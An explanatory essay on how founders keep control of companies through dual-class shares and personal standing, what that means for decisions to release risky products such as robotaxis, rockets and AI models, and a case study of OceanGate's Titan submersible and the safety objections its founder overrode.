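# Founder control and the decision to release risky technology

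## How founders keep control, and what a release decision is

Founder control is a founder's power to decide what a company does, or to choose the people who decide, against the wishes of its other owners. It can rest on votes, usually through special shares, or on the founder's standing with directors, staff and investors. Founders have this power at many of the companies that build self-driving cars, rockets and artificial intelligence (AI) models. Such products can harm people who own no part of the company and had no say in its plans, so it matters who judges whether a product is ready and who can refuse to release it.

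That judgment is a release decision, which is the choice to put a product, feature or model into use by people outside the company, or to widen that use. The companies discussed here include OceanGate, whose founder piloted its submersible Titan on the 2023 dive that killed everyone aboard, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Boeing serves as a contrast because it had no controlling founder when two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed.

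### From shareholders to product launch

Shareholders in an ordinary company almost never vote on a product. They influence releases indirectly, by electing the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, sets that person's pay and can dismiss them. The chief executive either makes the release decision or delegates it to a product head, a chief engineer or a committee. Engineers and testers provide the evidence for the decision.

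A safety objection usually starts with a junior employee, such as an engineer who sees a bad test result and takes it to a manager. Some companies give a safety officer or committee an internal veto, meaning the power to stop a release without the chief executive's agreement, and the objection may succeed there. If the chief executive goes ahead with the release despite the objection, that is an override. The objector can then appeal to the board, which can order a delay or replace the chief executive. After the board, the objector can turn to the shareholders, who can elect other directors or bring a derivative suit, a lawsuit on the company's behalf against its own directors or officers. The objector can also go to a regulator at any point.

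When a founder is chief executive and holds most of the votes, anyone who disagrees with the founder's decision can still formally appeal to the board, but the founder can replace the board's members.

### The arithmetic of extra votes

A founder who has sold most of the company can still hold most of the votes, because companies can issue dual-class shares: one class of stock carries more votes per share than another. Suppose a company has N shares. The founder owns a fraction b of them, each with k votes, and every other share carries one vote. The founder then casts kbN votes and everyone else casts (1 − b)N. Dividing the founder's votes by the total, N cancels:

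founder's share of the votes = kb / (kb + 1 − b)

If a founder owns a fraction b of the company's stock in shares that carry k votes each, and every other share carries one vote, the founder has a majority when kb is greater than 1 − b, or equivalently when b is greater than 1/(k + 1). With ten votes a share, the founder needs more than one-eleventh of the stock, or about 9.1%. With twenty, the threshold is one twenty-first, or about 4.8%.

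| Votes per founder share | Equity needed for a majority | Votes with 5% of equity | Votes with 10% | Votes with 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 13.6% | 25% | 42.9% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 34.5% | 52.6% | 71.4% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 51.3% | 69.0% | 83.3% |

The law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small Minority Controllers*, give the same result in whole numbers. Of 1,000 shares, a controller holds 91 with ten votes each and the public holds 909 with one vote each, so the controller wins by 910 votes to 909. Their threshold for five-vote shares, 18.2%, is a slip; it should be one-sixth, or 16.7%. High-vote shares usually carry 10 to 20 times as many votes as ordinary shares, according to the law firm Cooley, and US exchanges set no maximum.

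The formula assumes that only the founder has shares with extra votes, which is often untrue. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, held shares with seventy votes each and owned about 10% of the equity. The formula would give him nearly 89% of the votes, but he had 63.5%, largely because other early investors held shares with seven votes each.

Founders also want to sell shares without losing control, and the usual terms make this easier. In 92% of the dual-class companies that Bebchuk and Kastiel examined, a high-vote share turns into an ordinary one when its owner sells it to an outsider. This reduces the total number of votes, so the founder keeps a larger fraction of them than if the sold shares kept their extra votes. For example, if a company has 100 shares and the founder owns 40 with ten votes each, while the other 60 have one vote each, the founder has 400 of the 460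 votes. If the founder sells 20 shares and they convert, the founder still has 200 of 280 votes, or 71.4%. If those shares kept their ten votes, the founder would have 200 of 460, or 43.5%, and would lose the majority.

Some companies go further and sell the public shares with no votes. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, did this when it went public. Its two founders then held about 36% of the equity and 89% of the votes. A company can later give all its shareholders more non-voting shares as a dividend, and the founders can sell theirs without losing any votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that Snap's founders could reduce their combined stake to 2.8% of the equity and still keep a majority of the votes.

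A company's charter can also give a founder or family control regardless of their stake. The family behind the New York Times Company elects 70% of its board with less than 11% of the equity. At about a quarter of the dual-class companies in Bebchuk and Kastiel's data, control rested on a fixed right like this. Among all the companies in the data, existing terms would have let the controller keep control with less than 10% of the equity at more than 80%, and with less than 5% at more than 30%.

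### Controlled companies and sunset clauses

Stock exchanges normally require most of a listed company's directors to be independent, meaning that they have no material relationship with the company. They exempt controlled companies, which the 2026 rulebook of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) defines as companies in which one person, group or other company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors. The test depends on votes, not ownership, so a founder whose ten-vote shares make up 9.1% of the equity can meet it.

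A controlled company is exempt from the rules requiring a majority of independent directors on its board and independent committees to nominate directors and set executive pay. It must disclose that it is using the exemption. If the controller's share of the votes falls to half or less, the company has a year to appoint an independent majority, but it must start changing its committees immediately.

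Even then, the company must have an audit committee of independent directors, which must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting and auditing. The rule doesn't require a similar channel for an engineer who thinks a vehicle is unsafe. The exchange rules don't apply to private companies such as OceanGate.

A sunset clause ends the extra votes after a set time or event. Cooley describes clauses that take effect after a number of years, when the high-vote holders' stake falls below a threshold, or when the founder dies, becomes incapacitated or stops working for the company. Among technology companies that listed in 2023 and 2024, the time limits ran from seven years at Klaviyo, a marketing-software company, to twenty at Tempus AI, a medical-data company. The large firms that advise investors on how to vote want a limit of seven years or less. Of nine companies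 that listed with unequal votes in the first half of 2024, four had no sunset clause.

The threshold at which a founder's extra votes end matters as much as having a clause that ends them. Zynga's extra votes were to end when the high-vote shares fell below 10% of the company's voting power. Because those shares carried up to seventy votes each, its founder, Mark Pincus, could have sold down to 0.15% of the equity without triggering the clause. Bebchuk and Kastiel call this "a fig leaf". Other clauses have worked. Twilio, Yelp and Box all moved to a single class of shares after high-vote ownership fell below the level in their charters.

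### How common unequal votes are

American companies were more likely in 2025 than in 2000 to have shares with unequal votes at their initial public offering (IPO), when they first sell shares to the public. The finance scholars Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, find that the proportion rose from about 10% to about 35%. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who keeps the standard list of US offerings, reports a steeper rise in *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), from 6.6% (25 of 380) to 41.1% (37 of 90).

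Adams and Ferreira take their dual-class labels from Ritter's list, but their counts differ from his, probably because they cover different companies. Ritter treats any company with two or more classes of shares as dual-class. Adams and Ferreira exclude UP-Cs, in which a listed company holds its business through a partnership and the earlier owners typically hold a second class of shares for their votes. They include companies that reached the market by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell that raises money before looking for a business. Figures for single years are also noisy when only 90 companies list. Over longer periods the two sources are close. Ritter's pooled yearly figures give 10.3% for 2000–2012 and 22.8% for 2013–2025, compared with 10.0% and 25.9% in Adams and Ferreira.

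Dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes, are most common at large technology companies. Adams and Ferreira report that dual-class companies made up close to 95% of the market value of technology companies that listed from 2020 to 2022, and again in 2025. SpaceX, whose June 2026 offering was the largest on record, gave its insiders shares with ten votes each. The dual-class share is smaller by number of companies, and sources differ on how large it is. In Ritter's table, dual-class companies have never made up more than half of a year's technology offerings, while Adams and Ferreira describe them as most of the total since 2020.

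Most founders who run a company when it goes public have no shares with extra votes. In Adams and Ferreira's data, 774 of the 993 companies with a founder as chief executive at the offering had a single class of stock. If these founders can get their way against the other owners, it is usually not because of extra votes.

### Control without a majority

Part of the explanation is still arithmetic, because a holder of 30% of the votes needs only two-sevenths of the rest to win an election in which everyone votes, and fewer if some shareholders don't vote. In a discussion with Bebchuk and Kastiel on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance, about 30% was the working figure for effective control of a company with one class of shares.

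Some chief executives have great power with far less than that. Hamdani and Kastiel (2023), in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, trace it to a common belief among investors that only this person can produce exceptional returns. Their argument depends on people holding the belief, whether or not it is correct. Reed Hastings ran Netflix with under 2% of its shares and for years ignored shareholders' demands for changes to its governance. Steve Jobs held less than 1% of Apple. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (2025) also emphasizes charisma over the size of a stake.

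The belief influences directors through the share price. Suppose investors value a company at $100 billion with its founder and at $70 billion without. A director who cares only about shareholders then has a reason to tolerate any conduct that costs the company less than $30 billion, if the only way to stop it is to lose the founder. Gaps of this size can occur in practice. After Carlos Ghosn, who led the carmakers Renault and Nissan, was arrested in late 2018, both companies' shares fell by about a third. Hamdani and Kastiel doubt that more independent directors would help much, because even directors with no loyalty to the chief executive can share the market's belief.

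Many boards are also compliant because the directors are friends of the founder or owe their wealth to the company. The two causes can be hard to separate. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, a January 2024 ruling on Elon Musk's pay at Tesla, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the company had wrongly described key directors as independent. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the court also used the "superstar CEO" idea in finding that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of that award, although he held well under half the votes.

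Staff loyalty can also help a founder keep control. If engineers and researchers joined because of the founder and can easily find other jobs, a board that dismisses the founder may be left with no one to run the company's products. OpenAI's board faced that threat in November 2023. Loyalty also has an earlier, less visible effect, because some of the employees who would have to raise a safety objection or use an internal veto will share the founder's confidence in the product.

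Control that rests on standing has limits that voting control does not. Hamdani and Kastiel argue that it disappears when investors lose faith, and that boards will resist once the expected damage exceeds what they think the person is worth. Apple, for example, pushed Jobs out in the 1980s. A founder with a majority of the votes keeps control even if investors lose faith, which is why Hamdani and Kastiel leave people like Mark Zuckerberg of Meta out of their theory. Musk appears to see the difference. Adams and Ferreira note that in 2025 he defended a demand for more control at Tesla, which has one class of shares, by saying he was uncomfortable building a "robot army" there if he could then be ousted.

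Under the second of those limits, boards and investors weigh the damage a risky technology could do to the company. They count harm to a passenger or a bystander only through the resulting lawsuits, fines and lost sales. Hamdani and Kastiel likewise conclude that, for misconduct generally, shareholders who benefit from a superstar will tolerate harm to third parties as long as it does not cost the company much.

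Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, passed a statute in 2025 that narrows the legal definition of this kind of control. According to the legal blog LexBlog, a stockholder with less than a third of the votes now counts as controlling only if they have a contractual right to appoint most of the board. Many influential founders hold less than a third. The classification matters mainly because courts review deals between a controlling stockholder and the company, such as pay or mergers, more strictly. A product launch is not such a deal, so even a founder who meets the test will seldom face the stricter review over a release.

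### Four kinds of release decision

Releasing a product involves at least four different choices about its exposure to the public, and a founder's control affects each one differently.

First use is when outsiders use a product for the first time, as when a submersible takes its first paying passenger or a developer opens a new model to customers. The evidence for the decision comes from tests, simulation and comparison with older products. If the people deciding can't agree, the product isn't released, so delay favours whoever objects to the release.

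Wider use means more customers, more cities or more hours of operation for a product already in service. The product itself doesn't have to change. If a robotaxi has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious crash on each trip, a fleet making a thousand trips a day will have one about every three years, and a fleet making a hundred thousand a day will have one about every ten days. Companies tend to expand in steps, and each step may look too small to bring to a board.

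Removing a safeguard makes each use of a product riskier, often without giving the product a new name or launch date. For example, a company might take the human safety driver out of a test car, relax a chatbot's filters, or drop a test it used to require. Because the change can look like a matter of cost or convenience, the request may go to a product manager, even though a launch of the same product would have gone to a safety committee.

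Withdrawal means taking a product out of use or restricting it. It is also a release decision, because a company that keeps a product on the market after bad news is choosing each day to release it. Delay favours the company in these cases, since the objector has to persuade someone to act, often before anyone has established the cause of an accident, and acting visibly hurts revenue and reputation. A safety officer who can refuse to sign a launch form may have no power to order a recall.

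### Three checks on the person who decides

Board oversight is the directors' power to demand information, set conditions on a release, and replace the chief executive. Delaware law also gives directors a duty to set up, and attend to, a system that reports serious risks to the board. Shareholders can enforce this duty by derivative suit. Hamdani and Kastiel think this threat is needed because the board of a company led by a superstar might otherwise prefer to ignore such risks. However, the suit comes after the harm, and it compensates the company rather than the people who were hurt. Directors are also in a weak position against a founder with a majority of the votes, because if they dismiss the founder as chief executive, the founder can then vote them out.

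An internal veto can stop a release early because the person who holds it is close to the evidence. Its value depends on who can dismiss that person and whether the veto covers expansions and the removal of safeguards or only first use. It also depends on whether an override has to go to the board or can happen in private, since a veto that the chief executive can cancel without telling anybody is closer to advice.

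Outside regulation is the one check whose authority does not come from the founder's company. Prior approval requires a regulator to agree before anyone uses the product, as with new airliners and commercial rocket launches in the United States. Self-certification lets the maker declare that the product meets the standards, as US carmakers do for new cars, and the regulator may check afterwards. A regulator who acts after release has to find the problem, establish its cause and order a recall or a halt while the product is in use. Prior approval puts the burden of proof on the company, though the regulator still relies heavily on test results the company supplies.

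## Does founder control make releases safer or riskier? Arguments and statistical evidence

Legal scholars developed the best-known arguments about founder control to work out whether outside shareholders gain or lose money when they cannot outvote a founder. The arguments were not meant to explain accidents, so applying either one to safety requires an extra premise.

### The case for control

Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, argue that founders want control mainly so that they can finish what they started. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

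1. A founder has a plan and sincerely expects it to beat the market, but outsiders cannot fully check it, because it rests partly on the founder's experience or intuition.
2. The plan takes years, and there will be setbacks.
3. After a setback, investors cannot tell a bad plan from bad luck. Even with the same facts, they may disagree with the founder about the future.
4. Investors with enough votes will therefore sometimes fire the founder or close the business when the plan would have worked.
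5. A founder with control can carry on, and if the plan succeeds, all the shareholders gain in proportion to their shares.

This is an argument about safety only if investors push for an early release, as they did in Goshen and Hamdani's main example. The investors who controlled Henry Ford's first car company wanted to start selling at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design. The investors eventually shut the company down. At his second company, Ford again resisted immediate production, and the investors brought in Henry Leland, who renamed the firm Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed. Ford insisted on keeping control of his third company, the Ford Motor Company.

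Goshen and Hamdani do not claim that the story proves Ford right, and Leland's success suggests the design was closer to ready than Ford thought. The five premises also do not imply that the founder will be the patient one. The same control would protect a founder who wanted to release a product while everyone else wanted more tests.

Goshen and Hamdani's argument also supports dual-class shares less than it may seem to, because they prefer companies with one vote per share, where a founder has to own a large part of the stock to keep control. They think dual-class companies have high agency costs, which are the losses investors bear when the people running a company manage it badly or serve themselves.

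### The case against control

Bebchuk and Kastiel's case in *The Perils of Small Minority Controllers* starts from what normally restrains the person in charge:

1. The chief executive of a company with many small shareholders usually owns little of it, but the shareholders can remove a chief executive who does badly.
2. A majority owner need not fear removal, but bears most of any loss.
3. A founder with most of the votes and a small stake need not fear removal and bears little of the loss.
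4. Control brings the founder private benefits, such as status, a legacy or the chance to move the world in a direction the founder favours.
5. The founder will therefore sometimes choose actions that cost the company more than they are worth.

Suppose the founder owns a fraction α of the company, and an action would cut the company's value by ΔV while giving the founder a private benefit B. The founder comes out ahead when

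αΔV < B

If the private benefit is worth $100 million, a founder with 25% of the stock will refuse once the loss to the company exceeds $400 million, while a founder with 5% will refuse only once it exceeds $2 billion. The loss a founder will tolerate also grows faster as the stake shrinks. Reducing the stake from 30% to 25% raises that loss from $333 million to $400 million, but reducing it from 10% to 5% raises the loss from $1 billion to $2 billion.

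The formula depends on the private benefit, B. If B is zero, a founder with 5% of the stock gets 5% of every gain and loss, and so wants the same decisions as any other shareholder. A small stake alone does not make a founder reckless. Applying the formula to safety also requires assuming that an early release gives the founder something other shareholders don't get, such as the fame of being first. That is plausible for rockets and AI models, but a fatal accident can also damage a founder's reputation more than anyone else's, which would be a private reason to wait.

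Bebchuk and Kastiel also acknowledge a possible advantage of small stakes. An owner whose fortune is tied up in one company may avoid risks that investors with money in hundreds of companies would take, and a founder with a small stake may be closer to those investors' view. Passengers and bystanders, however, would be better off with the more cautious owner.

Outside shareholders can also favor excessive risk. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder may expose a company to too much risk while pursuing a "fanciful vision". It makes a similar complaint about hedge funds, whose managers take a share of the profits and so have strong reasons to take large risks.

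### Whose estimate counts, and which harms

Suppose a release will earn a company $1 billion, but with probability p it will cause a disaster that costs the company $30 billion. The company's expected gain, in billions of dollars, is 1 − 30p. The founder puts the chance of disaster at 2% and the safety team puts it at 4%. The disaster would also do $30 billion of harm to people outside the company, which the company would not have to pay for.

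| Estimated chance of disaster | Expected result for the company | Expected result including harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (founder) | +$0.4 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| 4% (safety team) | −$0.2 billion | −$1.4 billion |

Counting only the company's own costs, the founder would release the product and the safety team would hold it. Founder control determines whose estimate the company acts on. Liability, meaning the harm the company must pay for, determines which costs matter to its owners. If the company had to pay for all the harm, the break-even probability would fall from 3.3% to 1.7%, and even the founder's estimate would be a reason to wait.

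Experience is unlikely to settle the disagreement in time. Even fifty similar releases without a disaster would be only modest evidence for the founder, because a record that clean has a 36% chance of occurring if the true risk is 2% per release and a 13% chance if it is 4%.

A founder's private benefit from being first can affect the decision to release even when everyone agrees on the risk. If the risk is 4%, the company's expected loss is $200 million. A founder with 25% of the stock bears $50 million of that, and a founder with 5% bears $10 million. If being first is worth $20 million to the founder, only the one with the smaller stake will release the product.

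Liability is also capped, because shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. If the company in the example were worth $10 billion, its owners would expect to gain $0.6 billion from the release even at the safety team's estimate of 4%. This problem exists at any company, whether or not a founder controls it. Shill (2023) is unusual in the debate over dual-class shares because it focuses on their costs to society rather than to investors.

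### Whether extra votes prevent removal

Bebchuk and Kastiel's third premise, that shareholders cannot remove such a founder, is partly testable. In *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) tracked chief executives until July 2025 at US venture-backed companies that went public from 2002 to 2020. The median chief executive lasted 5.6 years after the offering at dual-class companies and 4.4 years at similar companies with one class of stock. The gap arose because other firms bought the single-class companies more often. The researchers found no significant difference after excluding departures caused by these acquisitions.

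They also estimated that 66% of departures at dual-class companies, and 59% at the others, would not have happened if the company had performed well. This difference could easily be due to chance. Adams and Ferreira studied a broader set of companies and likewise found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay longer.

The ride-hailing company Lyft is an example of this. When it went public in 2019, its two founders held shares that carried twenty votes each, which gave them about 48% of the votes. An investors' association warned that they would rule "as supreme monarchs in perpetuity". Four years later one of them, Logan Green, stepped down as chief executive and an outsider took over.

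These results weaken the claim that extra votes keep a founder in the job whatever happens. They are weaker evidence about safety, because "performance" here means returns to shareholders. A founder who leaves after losing investors' money might have stayed after a product injured strangers. A founder can also give up the job without giving up control. Green became chair of Lyft's board, and a founder who keeps a majority of the votes can still elect the directors who oversee the next chief executive.

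The threat of removal may not encourage safety. According to *CEO turnover after product-harm crises*, companies are more likely to replace their chief executives after product recalls, especially when the company acted proactively and offered customers extensive remedies. Those recalls may have involved the worst defects, which could explain the pattern. But if boards punish the recall itself, a chief executive who fears dismissal has a reason to delay it, unlike a founder who can't be dismissed.

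### Product recalls

The study most relevant to founders and product safety is about executive pay. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes research by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak on 386 chief executives of public companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), from 2004 to 2011. They measured how much of each executive's pay came as stock options over two years, and whether the company had a recall in the following year. Options reward risk because they gain value when the share price rises but cost the holder nothing when it falls. Companies whose chief executives received a larger share of their pay in options had more recalls, though Gilroy gives no figure for the size of the effect.

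Adam Wowak says in Gilroy's article that founders were "more or less immune" to this effect, while NC State's summary describes the effect on them as weaker. The researchers suggest that founders care more about protecting their company than about a large payout. Another possibility is that founders already own so much stock that a few more options make little difference. The result concerns how founders respond to options and does not show that their companies have fewer recalls.

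Evidence on share ownership is less favorable to owners. Ujjal Kumar Mukherjee and three colleagues studied 2,144 medical device recalls at 50 public companies from 2002 to 2015, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In the US, the manufacturer usually decides when to recall a device, and the chief executive has a large say. Mukherjee says that "a 2% increase in the percentage of shares owned by the CEO" was associated with a 26-day delay in starting a recall. The increase could be two percentage points or 2% of the CEO's existing stake, and the effect would be much larger in the second case. For comparison, a researcher quoted by Carrier Management (2022) says companies take about 90 days on average to start a recall after discovering a defect in a medical product.

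This finding counts against the view that a large stake makes an owner careful. Waiting three more weeks nearly doubled the average fall in the share price, mainly for severe defects, so the executives with the most stock were slower to act even though acting sooner would have protected its value. They may have feared the immediate fall in price, or hoped the problem would turn out to be minor. However, the study does not isolate founders or people with voting control, and many chief executives in such companies own only a small percentage of the stock.

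A chief executive's time in the job may matter too. Carrier Management describes a study of consumer products in which recalls were 77% more likely during roughly the first three years of tenure than later. A new chief executive can blame a defect on the previous one, but a founder who has run the company from the start cannot, and may find it harder to admit that an early design was wrong.

Personality also complicates the comparison. In *When narcissistic CEOs meet power*, Byun and Al-Shammari (2021) examined recalls of packaged consumer goods from 2006 to 2013. Power from share ownership and power from formal position affected the relationship between narcissism and recalls differently. Young narcissistic CEOs were more likely to have recalls than older ones.

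Recalls are an ambiguous measure in all of this work, because a recall requires both a defect and a decision by the company or a regulator to act on it. A company with many recalls may make worse products, or it may withdraw bad ones more readily. The option-pay researchers interpret recalls as signs of mistakes in design and production, while the device researchers treat a fast recall as good conduct.

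### Injuries and earnings pressure

There is better evidence for the premise that financial markets can push companies to neglect safety. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compares workplace injuries at companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts with injuries at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. Companies that only just reach a forecast are more likely to have strained to do so. The sample was 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces at 868 firms, excluding financial firms and regulated industries, according to an article reproduced in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

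*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the researchers' summary of their study, reports that injury rates were roughly 12% higher at companies that only just met their earnings forecasts. Injuries rose with cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and with higher output per worker. The pattern was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raised a company's compensation costs more, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

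This finding supports Goshen and Hamdani's worry about short-term pressure. It also supports the worked example's point about liability, because the pressure did less harm when injuries cost the company more. But founder control is not among the three moderating factors identified, so the claim that it prevents injuries remains untested. Dual-class companies also have analysts and profit forecasts, and a founder who cannot lose the job may still care about the share price.

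Market attention can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, and the relationship is stronger where internal governance is weak. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a company can be followed by many analysts without being just short of their forecast. Together, the findings suggest that shielding a founder from the market could remove useful scrutiny along with harmful pressure.

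Owners already bear some of the cost of workplace injuries. Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, in *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety*, cite an estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in injury rates lowers a company's value by 6.1%. But results for employees may not carry over to the public, because employees have unions, compensation schemes and a daily view of the hazards, and a pedestrian near a robotaxi usually has none of these.

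### What the statistics cannot settle

None of these studies compares accidents, injuries or pollution at companies with and without a controlling founder. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because founders do not get control at random. Grinapell, in a dissertation on technology companies, found that media coverage of founders before a company went public strongly predicted whether it would adopt dual-class shares. Famous founders may also choose newer and more dangerous products. If their companies had more accidents, the products could be the cause, and founder control might have had no effect on accidents or even reduced them.

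Researchers can match companies by size, age and industry, but not easily by how dangerous an untested product is. Comparisons will also be biased if boards dismiss the founders whose products go wrong, because the founders who remain in control will look safer than founders in general.

Studies of stock market data also leave out private companies such as Theranos and OceanGate. Eldar (2023), in *Dual-Class IPOs*, cites Theranos, which misled investors and customers about its blood tests, as one of several private companies where investors failed to restrain a dominant founder. Eldar also argues that many founders would keep their companies private if they could not go public with extra votes. Stock market studies are therefore a poor guide to the effects of banning dual-class shares, since some of the affected founders would keep control of private companies, which disclose less.

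Disasters are also rare. Suppose founder-controlled companies had a 2% chance of a disaster each year and other companies had a 1% chance. A researcher would need about 2,300 company-years of data for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test. With twenty companies in each group, that would take more than a century. Researchers therefore study recalls and workplace injuries, which are common enough to count. But these may have different causes from disasters, and a company with few injuries in its factory can still release an unsafe vehicle.

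Share prices provide far more data, but they reflect what owners gain or lose, not the harm to outsiders. In the worked example, if the founder is right that the chance of failure is 2%, the release succeeds 98 times out of 100 and the company earns its $1 billion. Averaged over good and bad outcomes, the owners gain $0.4 billion while outsiders lose $0.6 billion. Share prices at founder-controlled companies could therefore rise even if their releases cost outsiders more than they earn for owners.

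Even the effect on investors is disputed. Bebchuk and Kastiel cite several studies in which companies were worth less when insiders' share of the votes greatly exceeded their ownership stake, but Adams and Ferreira consider the evidence on value inconclusive. In *The Control Risk Premium* (2018), Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues found that dual-class companies controlled by founding families had low valuations, but their shares returned about 3.5 percentage points a year more than expected. They interpret the extra return as compensation for the risk of holding the shares, which doesn't measure the risk to anyone else.

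## OceanGate's Titan: a founder no one could stop

OceanGate was a private company in Everett, Washington, that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded on its way down, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive. Investigators interviewed former staff and examined emails and dive logs, so they could follow Rush's decisions one at a time. The two main American accounts are the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) and the National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025).

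### Rush's offices and the board

Rush was chief executive, secretary of the board, chief pilot and primary investor. The company's safety manual also required a safety officer, and several employees thought of Rush as holding that post because nobody could name anyone else who did. U.S. Coast Guard investigators attribute his control to this combination of roles, not to a particular share of the votes. When OceanGate took its final corporate form in 2011, its shareholders were Rush, his co-founder, a partnership called Natomas Partners and the OceanGate Foundation.

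The board had the formal power to stop Rush. The bylaws gave it authority over all the company's affairs, it met regularly, and it had six members at the time of the implosion. But the directors depended mainly on Rush for information. OceanGate had presented one of them, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, as a source of regulatory expertise, but he told investigators that he had none and had told Rush so several times. He could not remember any director opposing a plan at a meeting or raising concerns about whether the Titan complied with regulations. He still described Rush as "a hero". Hamdani and Kastiel's point that directors can share the market's faith in a chief executive seems to apply here, even though OceanGate had no public share price to protect.

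### A hull outside the rules

Deep-diving submersibles usually have a spherical steel or titanium hull. A sphere spreads the water pressure evenly, but it typically holds no more than three people. Rush wanted to carry five, in a craft light enough to transport cheaply, so he chose a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. The Titanic lies at about 3,800 metres, but an engineer at the American Bureau of Shipping testified that the bureau had not seen cylindrical hulls in use below 1,000 metres.

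ABS is a classification society, which checks a vessel's design against published rules and surveys the vessel during and after construction. Its rules did not allow carbon fibre for hulls that carry people. A builder with an unusual design could instead ask the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to approve it, but the tests were demanding. In one, the builder had to pressurise a full-scale hull repeatedly, and the number of dives allowed was half the number of test cycles, minus 1,000. Approval for even 100 dives therefore required 2,200 cycles, witnessed by an independent body. ABS had classed OceanGate's first submersible, the steel Antipodes, but OceanGate never asked it to class the Titan, and no other body certified the vessel.

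### Lochridge's report and the whistleblower complaint

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations and an experienced submersible pilot, inspected the first Titan as the engineers prepared to hand it over to his team. On 18 January 2018 he submitted a report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He thought the company should resolve them before trials of the submersible.

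The next day Lochridge argued for more testing of the hull in a two-hour meeting with Rush and other senior staff, which Rush recorded. Rush said he had hired Lochridge for his attention to safety, but Lochridge's views were now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate dismissed Lochridge on 23 January, citing an impasse with Rush over the hull. Lochridge was responsible for the safety of crew and clients, but he could not hold the submersible back once Rush disagreed.

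In February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles claims of retaliation against seamen who report safety problems. An OSHA investigator emailed the Coast Guard about the case, but a later forensic search found that the email never reached the officer it was meant for. In June OceanGate sued Lochridge. Its accusations included sharing confidential information with OSHA. The OSHA investigator saw the lawsuit as a "big red flag", but he had a backlog of cases and never started the investigation. Lochridge withdrew his complaint in December, citing the emotional toll of the legal fight.

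The U.S. Coast Guard calls this a missed opportunity, because early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or give up its Titanic plans. The lost email may have mattered more than OSHA's backlog, because OSHA had to decide whether the dismissal was retaliation, while the Coast Guard was the agency that could inspect the submersible. Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard himself.

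Experts outside the company also tried to change Rush's mind. In March 2018 members of the Marine Technology Society, a professional association, drafted a letter warning that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. More than 20 people in the submersible industry signed it. The society decided its rules barred it from officially sending the letter, but Rush got a copy. He phoned the chair of the society's submersibles committee to complain and said he was leaving the group. The signers had no authority over him, and he went ahead with the tests.

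### The engineer who refused

Rush took the first hull to 3,939 metres on a solo dive in December 2018. The following April he took three other people to 3,760 metres. One of them, who owned and piloted another submersible, heard noises like gunshots and wrote to Rush that they suggested a flaw in one part of the hull. He asked what would make Rush stop diving. Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives to collect data, but gave no criteria for stopping.

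OceanGate's director of engineering then refused to approve that summer's Titanic expedition, because the hull was flexing too much and the monitoring data suggested serious structural problems. Rush agreed to more test dives first. On 29 May, before one of them, a pilot with a flashlight found a crack about four feet long in the hull.

The refusal may have saved lives by delaying the expedition long enough for the pilot to find the crack. According to a former director of engineering, Rush wanted to grind the crack out and dive again within three weeks. OceanGate cancelled the expedition and told customers that its support ship had withdrawn, without mentioning the crack.

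In July OceanGate fired the director of engineering who had refused. By his account, Rush told him that two board members thought he should have known the hull was compromised, and that either he or Rush had to go. Rush then said, "It's not going to be me." If this is accurate, at least two board members responded to a safety failure, but the company fired the person who had tried to prevent it. By 2023 OceanGate had no director of engineering.

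### Avoiding inspection

American law requires the Coast Guard to inspect any submersible that carries even one passenger for hire. OceanGate tried to get its submersible Antipodes certified and found it could not meet the requirements. It then had the Antipodes designated as an oceanographic research vessel, a category exempt from inspection. The Coast Guard can issue this designation without visiting the vessel, but the owner may use the vessel only for research or teaching. When Coast Guard offices refused to let OceanGate carry paying passengers under the designation, the company began calling them "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists".

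Calling customers "mission specialists" did not change their legal status. Under the statute, a crew member counts as a passenger unless the vessel's operator pays them for work on board and they have paid nothing for the trip. Most of OceanGate's mission specialists paid $105,129 for the 2021 expedition, and the price rose to $250,000 in 2022 and 2023. Many did little or no scientific work.

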